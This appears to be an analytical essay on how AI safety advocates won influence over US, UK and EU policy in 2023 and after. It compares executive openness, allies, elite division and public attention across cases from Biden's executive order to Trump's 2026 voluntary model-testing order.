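While safety advocates were making their case in Washington, companies were also hiring lobbyists to work on AI. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counts 3,410 such hirings in 2023, up from 1,552 in 2022. It counts a lobbyist once for each client, so the 2023 total represents 2,136 people. Many of them did not oppose safety testing, and the total does not show when in the year companies hired them.

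The advocates did not face a campaign against their main argument until 2024. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) describes a loose effort, led by IBM and Meta, to persuade Congress that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. According to the article, key lawmakers had already toned down their warnings. The companies were still divided in 2024, so if division alone had given the advocates their influence in Congress, they should have kept it.

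The White House did not take sides between the companies. Meta and OpenAI signed the same commitments in July 2023, and both supported the statement on testing at Bletchley Park. Officials seem to have looked for terms that every large developer could accept. Voluntary testing went ahead without opposition from any leading company, while licensing, which IBM, LeCun and even Clark opposed, made no progress. This fits the view that a lack of opposition mattered more than division, though licensing, unlike voluntary testing, would also have needed a law from Congress.

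In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) argue that large technology companies now influence problems, proposals and politics, the three parts of Kingdon's scheme of policymaking. They had expected to find more clashes between companies and governments than they did, according to the National University of Singapore's *Big tech doesn’t just build the tools, it shapes the rules*. Their work is less useful on disputes within the industry because it mostly treats the largest companies as one kind of actor.

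### Would licences have protected large firms?

The idea of licensing had reached Congress before Altman testified. On 19 April, four weeks earlier, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already received it, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the document was not yet final. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included licences in their own plan for an AI law.

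Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a licensing regime would entrench the existing giants because only some companies could cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House official who had worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought that any limit on who may do "risky" work would favour the companies already in front. Both agreed with Andreessen about licences, although they started from almost the opposite position and wanted strict rules for the AI systems that people already use.

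Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs on large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems would not need a licence. Critics found it hard to separate this argument from the foundation's ties to both companies, but the argument can be judged without knowing anyone's motives.

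The effect of licensing on start-ups depends on the threshold above which a model needs a licence. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in tests and paperwork. A company that spends $100 million on training a model pays an extra 5 percent. A start-up with a $1 million model could not afford the licence, but it does not need one if the threshold is high enough. Levine is right up to this point. But when the start-up grows and wants to build a model above the threshold, it has to satisfy a regulator that its larger rivals have been dealing with for years, and a delay of several months could cost it more than the tests.

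Levine's answer also leaves out companies that depend on someone else's model. If the regulator required Meta to keep its weights secret as a condition of the licence, every start-up planning to build on the next Llama would lose access to those weights, however little computing power it used itself. Altman told senators that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but added that they would still have to "comply with things".

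Earlier in the year, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had given the critics some support. He said that releasing powerful models openly would become dangerous, but that safety was "not yet as salient" a reason for secrecy as competition (Fortune (2023)).

Most of the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 feared that companies would get weak rules or no rules. There were 17 interviews, one of them with a group, and none of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Only three interviewees discussed using AI rules to affect competition, and one of those said that barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees also thought that industry had not captured American AI policy so far. The sample is small, and the lead author held a fellowship at RAND, which had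 been promoting licences, so the interviews don't settle whether Raji was right.

The companies' response to a California bill in 2024 is better evidence of their motives. The bill, SB 1047, would have required documentation and safety reviews from the largest developers of a narrow class of models. A company that wanted regulation to protect it from small competitors should have liked the bill. OpenAI opposed it, 15 months after Altman had called regulation essential, and Anthropic first objected and then gave it hedged support. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, takes this as proof that the industry's enthusiasm for regulation in 2023 was shallow. The response also weakens the theory that the companies had backed regulation to lock in an advantage, although OpenAI may have wanted a federal licence and still disliked a state law.

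### Did catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Unlike the split between companies, the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics advocates passes the theory's first test, because it existed before officials invited the safety side in. It is older than ChatGPT, but it became much more public in June 2023, when the journal Nature published a call to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was doing harm today.

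The best argument on the ethics side is that legislators' attention is limited. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that people in Washington felt they would get "one shot" at AI before Congress lost interest. If that is right, every hearing about engineered pandemics takes time that legislators could have spent on faulty benefit systems or biased hiring software. He also asked how likely the predicted catastrophes were and how anyone could know. The safety side could answer only with a wide range of guesses.

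Deepak P. (2024) argues in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* that an emphasis on safety can hide the most common harms. For example, an AI system might reject a job applicant for reasons that correlate with race, even though the software has no bug and nobody has hacked it. If the system gives no reason for its decision, the applicant cannot prove discrimination, and the company can go on calling the system safe. Biden's order required developers to share safety test results with the government, which would not help this applicant. Deepak P. also claims that talk of safety weakened the EU's AI law, but a comparison between the wording of a 2021 draft and a 2023 press release is too little evidence for that claim.

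On the safety side, *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds directly to Nature's editorial. Its title refers to the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. People insure their houses against fire for the same reason. One can accept this principle without believing that extinction is probable or that discrimination is unimportant. But the principle does not establish how much attention is enough, and the ethics side's complaint was about the amount.

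In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether concern about existential risk displaces concern about immediate harms among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different risks.

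The items about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The items did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People rated these harms as more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read. In one of the three experiments, the catastrophe group rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests and disappeared in the next, larger experiment.

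This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about discrimination, but much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can easily worry about two things at once, while a minister has one summit to plan and a limited number of staff.

The evidence from the policies is mixed. Biden's order gave the two sides' concerns about equal space, so there is little sign of displacement in Washington. London is a better case for the critics, because the advocates' subjects dominated the Bletchley Park roundtables on risk and the government let the board of its data ethics centre lapse in the same year. Even there, the shift in the Taskforce's budget mostly displaced plans to spread AI through public services, and no one has identified any money that the Taskforce took from work on discrimination.

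Companies may have done more to keep some harms off the agenda than AI safety advocates did. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the industry's focus on generating text and images lets people ignore the police, military and surveillance uses of its technology.

No official seems to have recruited the safety advocates to defeat the ethics advocates, and Bruce Reed took proposals from both. The clearest official attempt to use one side's argument against the other targeted the safety advocates and came after the main decisions. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* reports that early in 2024 a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee added that it could not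 rule out catastrophe.

### Parties and departments

AI was not a partisan subject in Congress in 2023. Blumenthal called the May hearing "very deeply and broadly bipartisan", and senators competed mainly to show how worried they were. The law firm Pillsbury lists three Democrats (Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker) and one Republican (Graham) who supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing. Kennedy, also a Republican, asked the witnesses to assume both that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone and that Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating in a hurry. The second assumption was an early version of the objection that his party later took up.

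The advocates' network had people in the offices of both parties. Politico reported in October that Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and for Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, relied most on these three senators for AI legislation. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, and his office would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. After Alstott testified in September, the Republican Mitt Romney said the evidence had confirmed "the fright that exists in my soul".

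Few politicians in either party disagreed with the advocates, so neither party could easily use them against the other, and almost any senator could associate with them at little political risk. Senators' agreement that AI was frightening led to hearings and frameworks but not to a law. Anyone who tried to write the details faced disagreements about agencies, licences and open models.

British politics was similar. Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of rival parties, had endorsed the same laboratory for testing AI. Greg Clark, the MP who pressed Sunak's officials hardest over the missing AI bill, belonged to Sunak's own party.

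The potential split in the American government was more obvious. Security officials had reason to restrict powerful chips and models, while economic officials had reason to help American companies sell them. Both groups could find support among the people around AI safety, since Ben Buchanan's work on chip controls served the security officials and the companies that had signed the extinction statement wanted to keep growing.

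In practice the division was not clear-cut. The Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business, also enforces export controls, and Biden gave it responsibility for the reports on frontier models and the new AI Safety Institute. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, did not consistently argue for restraint. The AI Now Institute notes that in an October 2024 speech he urged more investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Officials who wanted tighter control of chips could cite China's military ambitions and did not need support from people who feared losing control of AI.

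In London, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was supposed both to attract AI companies and, through the Taskforce, to look for dangers in their products. The nearest thing to a rift was between the department, whose March white paper called rules for language models premature, and Downing Street, which by June wanted to lead the world on safety. Henry de Zoete's reported decision to take the companies' warnings to the cabinet secretary partly fits the theory, because it shows an adviser using outsiders' alarm to move the government. But it looks like ordinary persuasion, and no minister is known to have resisted. Security officials sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, which suggests that the two sides of Whitehall shared responsibility for the subject. Government papers could still reveal a fight when the archives open.

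### Washington and London compete to lead

Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, and the United States had most of the AI companies. The two governments had agreed in June to work together, but in the autumn they made separate announcements within a week. Sunak promised a British AI Safety Institute, Biden signed the executive order two days before the summit opened, and Kamala Harris announced an American institute in a London speech while delegates were meeting at Bletchley Park.

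The executive order cannot have been a reply to the British summit, since White House staff had been working on it all summer and its deadlines came from American law and politics. The summit probably affected the date, because an administration that wanted its vice president to arrive with something to show had good reason to finish by the end of October. The American institute is more likely to have been an attempt to upstage Britain, since Harris announced it only six days after Sunak had promised his and it was not in the executive order.

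Harris also disagreed with Sunak, without naming him, about what safety meant. She accepted that threats to humanity's existence were profound and needed global action, but said that "additional threats" were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". She described people hurt by faulty or discriminatory AI systems. By her definition, an AI system that wrongly cut off someone's health care was a safety problem, just like one that helped to build a weapon. The AI Now Institute reads the speech as an implicit answer to a summit dominated by existential risk.

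This is the clearest case in 2023 of an official using outsiders' arguments, here those of AI ethics advocates, to mark a difference from a rival. The White House had adopted their principles a year earlier, so the advocates did not owe their access to the rivalry, but the British agenda gave Harris an occasion to present those principles to an international audience.

Some of the people the wider definition was meant to please were wary of it. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, called the speech smart politics but warned that the word "safety" would narrow the remedies. Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, compared this to the Truman administration's promise to Black Americans of a "right to safety" from mob violence. According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, whose account Chen follows, reformers then had to argue about whether the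 police followed proper procedure, and found it harder to object to the growth of policing itself. Similarly, a union that accepts "safe AI" as its goal may get an audit of the software that monitors its members when it wanted the monitoring to stop.

The rivalry helped AI safety advocates in London more than in Washington. Britain could not compete with American companies or American spending, so Sunak needed something that no other government had. A team that could test frontier models was cheap and quick to build. Few people outside the companies knew how to test these models, and many of those who did were AI safety researchers. Sunak needed their skills so that Britain could be first. He did not need their arguments to defeat Biden, because the two leaders broadly agreed about the risks. Other governments soon wanted to take part, and by the end of 2023 South Korea and France had agreed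 to host later summits.

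## Which dimension mattered most

ChatGPT became available in Washington, London and Brussels on the same day, but AI safety advocates got very different results in the three capitals. They also did better at the White House than in Congress, although they had allies in both. The table compares these four cases from 2023 with three from after Biden and Sunak left office. The ratings are rough, and because anyone making them already knows how each case ended, it is tempting to see openness wherever the advocates succeeded.

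| Case | Attention | Allies | Executive openness | Elite division | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | High | Strong, inside and outside | Very willing, limited legal power | Companies split on licensing but not on testing | Voluntary commitments, an order with reporting duties, a small institute |
| Downing Street, 2023 | High | Strong, several with posts | Very willing, ample power, no wish to legislate | Little | £100 million, a testing body, a summit, no law |
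| US Congress, 2023 | High | Strong, in both parties' offices | No single decision-maker; Senate leaders willing | Agreement on the danger, not on the remedy | Nine forums, a roadmap, no general AI law |
| EU AI Act talks, late 2023 | High | Present, as part of a wider coalition | Power shared between the Parliament and member states | Sharp, over general-purpose models | A binding law |
| White House, early 2025 | High for AI, low for its dangers | Outsiders remained, those in office left | Closed | Opponents now organised | 2023 order rescinded, institute kept and renamed |
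| British government, 2024–26 | High | Some in government posts | Willing to test, hesitant to legislate | Little in public | Institute kept, no frontier AI law |
| White House, May–June 2026 | High after Claude Mythos | Mostly new ones | Wary, then partly open | Sharp, among officials and companies | Voluntary early access to models |

### The Senate forums

Congress is the best test of whether allies were enough. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings could not deal with AI and promised private "AI Insight Forums". He hosted nine between September and December with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. All three co-hosts had Horizon fellows in their offices.

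The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 17 guests, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as a co-founder of Anthropic and the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Malo Bourgon. Schumer began by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities of a disastrous and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence.

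Besides the advocates, the guests included a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Janet Haven of Data & Society, an institute better known for its work on present harms. Russell said afterwards that several guests had put their p(doom) at zero, and that these were almost exactly the guests with a financial interest in the matter. Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any part of the session, compared with five at the national security forum the same day.

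After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the Senate's committees to step in. Schumer called drafting comprehensive bipartisan legislation "exceedingly ambitious", according to Fortune (2023). In May 2024 the four hosts published a 31-page roadmap. *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024) contrasts it with Europe's approach because the roadmap did not even contemplate a comprehensive AI law. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, found few explicit guardrails in the roadmap but a call for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Jason Matheny had served, had proposed that figure. Policymakers can therefore repeat an ally's earlier proposal without doing much for AI safety.

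The advocates' own concerns got a few lines in the roadmap. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) lists support for funding the US AI Safety Institute and for a framework for deciding when an AI system is dangerous enough to classify as secret. The hosts also asked committees to define artificial general intelligence and work out how likely and how risky it was. The paper's list of priorities does not include licensing, which two other senators had proposed in September.

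Attention, allies and friendly hosts were not enough to produce a law. The main difference from the White House was that nobody in the Senate could approve a policy alone. The comparison is a little unfair to Congress, though, because passing a law that binds companies is much harder than signing an order that makes them send reports. Division does not explain the failure well, since Young said in November that he had heard less disagreement about the role of government than he expected.

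### Binding rules in Brussels

The European Union's experience suggests that advocates did not need a sympathetic head of government. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Safety advocates mainly pushed for the Act to cover general-purpose models, according to *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024). In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models and preferred codes of conduct. Negotiators still reached a deal in December that put extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

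The EU also created an AI Office to enforce the rules. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) points out that the office has a much stronger mandate than the British, American and Japanese institutes, which have no regulatory powers.

An open executive was therefore not necessary for a strong text. If a bill was already moving through a legislature, advocates could get a strong text just by adding to it. Neither Washington nor London had such a bill in 2023, so advocates there depended on what a president or prime minister would do without one.

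Brussels also comes closer than Washington or London to fitting the prediction about elite division. Governments and parliamentarians were already arguing when the advocates joined a broad coalition of civil society groups to save the bill. But the threat to the bill seems to have brought the advocates and these groups together, and there is no sign that officials recruited the advocates to defeat France. Leicht thinks the alliance made the advocates less popular with right-wing parties and businesses, which disliked much of the rest of the Act.

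### Washington after Biden

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris at the successor to the Bletchley Park summit, which the French had renamed the AI Action Summit. "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," he said, according to Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*.

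The advocates then lost access, as one would expect if executive openness had mattered most in 2023. RAND, CSET and Open Philanthropy still had money and experts, but the new White House did not want their help with an order on catastrophic risk. The allies who had worked for Biden left with him.

The executive order's reporting duties were the strongest measure the advocates won in Washington, and the president ended them with one signature. The US AI Safety Institute survived under a new name. It had little money and no power over companies, so opponents had much less reason to attack it.

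### London after Sunak

The prediction about a change of leader fits Britain less well. Labour defeated Sunak in July 2024, and the institute kept its role under Keir Starmer and then under Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and now has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by the minister for AI. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

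At least one of the allies from 2023 is also back. Henry de Zoete, who brought the AI companies' warnings into Downing Street under Sunak, is now one of the institute's directors. At the end of November 2026 he and a fellow director wrote to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). That week Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could start to cause significant harm. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that Burnham has promised to push for major safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

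Sunak's openness in 2023 still mattered despite this continuity, because he gave the allies the institution from which they now advise his successors. Once it existed, it no longer needed a prime minister with a personal interest in AI. Labour also had a practical reason to keep it. Cavanaugh and Singer argue that early access to American models helps Britain with security and growth, which is close to what Sunak had hoped to gain.

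Labour has also kept Sunak's reluctance to legislate. Narayan said in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban.

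In his October speech Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but put more weight on expertise. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports the case for an institute, but the factory inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce, while the AI Security Institute depends on companies' consent.

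### The order Trump postponed and then signed

In 2026 a White House that disliked regulation adopted a weak version of a policy the advocates had wanted for years. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos, a model so capable at cyberattacks that the company limited its release. Officials spent weeks negotiating an order that would let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the plan.

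On 21 May the White House cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, with some invited executives already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, called the president that morning. Sacks feared that a voluntary system would become a licensing regime in practice. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Trump told reporters that he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

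He signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government up to 30 days' access to a model before the developer shares it with other "trusted partners". The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Like the leaked draft, the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

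The prediction about allies does poorly here, at least for the allies of 2023. People from the AI safety network would almost certainly have suggested tests for biological weapons, self-replication and loss of control, and the order has none of these. Its early testing resembles Sunak's deal with the companies, but also a "kick the tires" period that Frazier had proposed with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety towards AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

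Elite division mattered more than it had in 2023. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed, while the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were arguing over who should test the models. Trump's supporters were also divided. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others urged him to make testing compulsory, in a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First. But no official is known to have used the letter against Sacks, and the division's first effect was to stop the order.

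The same president rejected the plan and then accepted a shorter version within two weeks, so executive openness can change quickly, depending on who reaches him by phone. His officials were also more willing to use power than the order suggests. Kahn reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and the Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

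### Could public attention explain it all?

Perhaps none of these conditions mattered much, and politicians were responding to the public attention that ChatGPT brought to AI. This explanation fits the timing well. Britain announced its Taskforce less than four months after ChatGPT came out, the White House began meeting company heads within weeks of GPT-4, and Trump's officials wrote their order after Mythos. Some of the advocates had also made the same arguments to governments in 2021, with little success.

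Attention is much worse at explaining what the policies contained. Hardly any voters could have been asking for the questions about self-replication in Biden's order, or for its separate threshold for models trained on DNA. Attention can explain why Sunak wanted to do something about AI, but not why he hired people to look for dangerous abilities in frontier models instead of proposing a law on deepfakes.

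The policies of 2026 were also far from what people told pollsters they wanted. The day after Trump cancelled the signing, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters. In it, 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The order made testing voluntary and created no power to block models. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its poll deserves some caution, but other surveys also show that most Republicans worry about AI.

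Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians can ignore answers like these because people say they support AI safety rules when a pollster asks, but don't mention the subject when asked what matters most to them. Leicht also observes that world leaders had by then noticed that AI was important and had drawn other conclusions from it, such as the need to win a race. If attention to AI had been enough to get safety advocates a hearing in 2023, it should still have been enough in 2025.

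A more careful version of the attention theory would count only officials' attention. Sunak and his staff became alarmed in early 2023, as Bessent did in 2026, and then acted. But Sunak's alarm came partly from conversations with company heads and scientists, several of whom were allies of the advocates. Once the theory includes the people who explained the danger to officials, it is no longer an alternative to the explanation based on allies.

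### Where the comparison is weak

Seven cases are very few, and they are not independent. The same companies signed agreements in Washington and at Bletchley Park, Jeff Alstott of RAND advised both governments, and Kamala Harris probably announced the American institute partly because Sunak had announced a British one.

The 2025 rescission is also weak evidence for the importance of Biden's openness, because too much else changed along with the president. The new president came from another party, officials changed, American fear of losing to China had grown, and opponents of safety rules had spent a year organising. Another Democratic president might have kept the order, and a Republican one might have cancelled it even if no company had objected.

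The most serious problem with sorting people by post is that the allies helped make the executives receptive. Some of Biden's and Sunak's apparent openness was the result of earlier work by people such as Matheny and de Zoete. The executives also influenced the allies, since Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth and Biden asked for Obama's help. Sorting by post shows who gets the credit for a particular act, but not how much a leader would have cared about AI without these people around him.

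### What practitioners think went wrong

Some people who work on AI policy have explained the rise and fall of their own influence. Leicht wrote in December 2024 that the policy window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". The advocates were trying to regulate dangers that did not exist yet, so companies would face paperwork immediately while the public would see no benefit for years. Briefings also left some officials with an exaggerated idea of how soon AI could help people create pathogens. When tests then suggested that existing models were of limited use for this, Leicht says, the advocates lost credibility.

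Leicht would have put more effort into the safety institutes, which meet less resistance because they place few burdens on anyone. Later events mostly support this advice. The American institute survived, although Leicht had feared for it because of its connection with Biden's order. But the institutes may have needed the more ambitious plans around them. The American one got much of its work from the order, and the approaching summit gave the British one some leverage over companies. The warnings about cyberattacks have held up better than those about pathogens. Biden's order covered models that could find and exploit software flaws, and Mythos later did this well enough to worry Trump's Treasury secretary.

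In the later essay, Leicht gives a different reason for the success of 2023. Politicians knew they were ignorant about AI, so an expert could explain it to them and add a warning about its dangers. Leicht regards Sunak as the most notable example. By 2025, politicians believed they understood AI, and they could quickly find out which side an expert had taken over California's SB 1047. This fits Peter Haas's claim that expert networks matter most when officials are uncertain. It also means allies and openness worked together, and the advocates could not repeat the method with people who had already heard the arguments.

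Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggests that interest may have declined because of changes of government, other urgent priorities, and a stronger sense of competition over AI. The British case suggests that a change of government was not enough by itself to cause the decline. Competition is a more plausible explanation, since Trump gave it as his reason for postponing the order in 2026.

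Whittlestone focuses more on what advocates should do when governments lose interest. They can try again to persuade people, or look for policies that also serve other goals, such as better preparation for cyberattacks. They can also draft rules that have no chance of passing today and keep them ready in case "a stunning new capability" or a high-profile failure revives concern. Mythos had such a capability, and the policy that followed was mainly about cybersecurity, which a government can support without accepting any theory about losing control of AI.

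Other advocates blame the decision to rely on a Democratic White House. They argue that an executive order has only one party's president behind it, so advocates should have insisted on Republican support before backing anything. The order could not have made people much safer on its own, because a company could report that a model was dangerous and then release it. Stronger measures would have needed Congress, and the order gave Republicans there a reason to distrust AI safety.

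Defenders of the order reply that Congress was not going to act soon anyway, and the Senate forums support this claim. They also say that a company required to report bad test results has a reason to avoid getting them, and that the order made it easier to discuss rules on how companies train models. Some think Republicans opposed Biden more than they opposed AI safety.

Events in 2026 give the last reply some support. In June a House Republican and a House Democrat jointly drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, though a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September Ted Cruz, who had attacked RAND's part in Biden's order two years earlier, was negotiating a Senate bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the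 Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government stop the release of an unsafe model. Alstott had recommended a similar power in 2023, but Biden's order left it out. The senators had not published a text, and such talks often fail, but Republican opposition was clearly not permanent.

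The British case is another reason to doubt that relying on one party was the main mistake. Sunak's government was also run by one party, yet its work on AI safety survived when another party took power. There, the advocates had won an institute that placed no duties on companies and that both main parties found useful. In Washington, they had tied their most important gains to an executive order full of policies that Republicans disliked for other reasons.

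### A ranking for each kind of result

Executive openness mattered most overall in 2023, though the ranking varies with the kind of result. Its absence would have changed the outcome most: there would have been no executive order and no summit, and the Taskforce would not have turned towards safety. Without the allies, Biden and Sunak would probably still have acted on AI, but with different policies.

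**Meetings** depended most on whether a leader wanted to hear about the subject. Attention mattered next most, because it made leaders curious. Allies helped with introductions, but people outside the AI safety network could also get meetings, as Biden's guests in San Francisco did. Legal power made no difference, since Schumer could not pass a law but could convene experts on extinction as easily as any president.

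**Posts** also depended mainly on executive openness, and almost as much on allies. Sunak had to be willing to appoint somebody like Hogarth, and such a person had to be available. Years of funding and training had produced many of the people who joined the two institutes. An ally already in office could create further posts, as Matheny did when he hired Buchanan.

The allies mattered most in shaping the policy texts, and RAND's contribution to Biden's order is the best evidence for this. They proposed licensing but got reporting duties, because the executive's legal power limited what was possible. In Brussels, where a bill already existed, advocates got binding rules even though no single executive was open to them.

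The amount of **money** depended most on the executive's control of the budget. Araujo and colleagues give the American institute's funding as $10 million for 2024–25 and the British institute's as £100 million until 2030. If those figures are right, Britain was spending less than twice as much a year as the United States. But a senior official had told MPs that the £100 million covered only two years, which would make it about six times as much. Either way, Sunak could find more money than Biden, whose administration had to ask Congress for it. Allies had more influence over the money's purpose than over its amount.

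Elite division mattered least for all four kinds of result in 2023, because officials in both capitals had little need for the advocates in disputes with their colleagues. It became important in 2026, when Trump's advisers and donors fought over the text of a single order, and the government's time with a new model fell from 90 days to 30.
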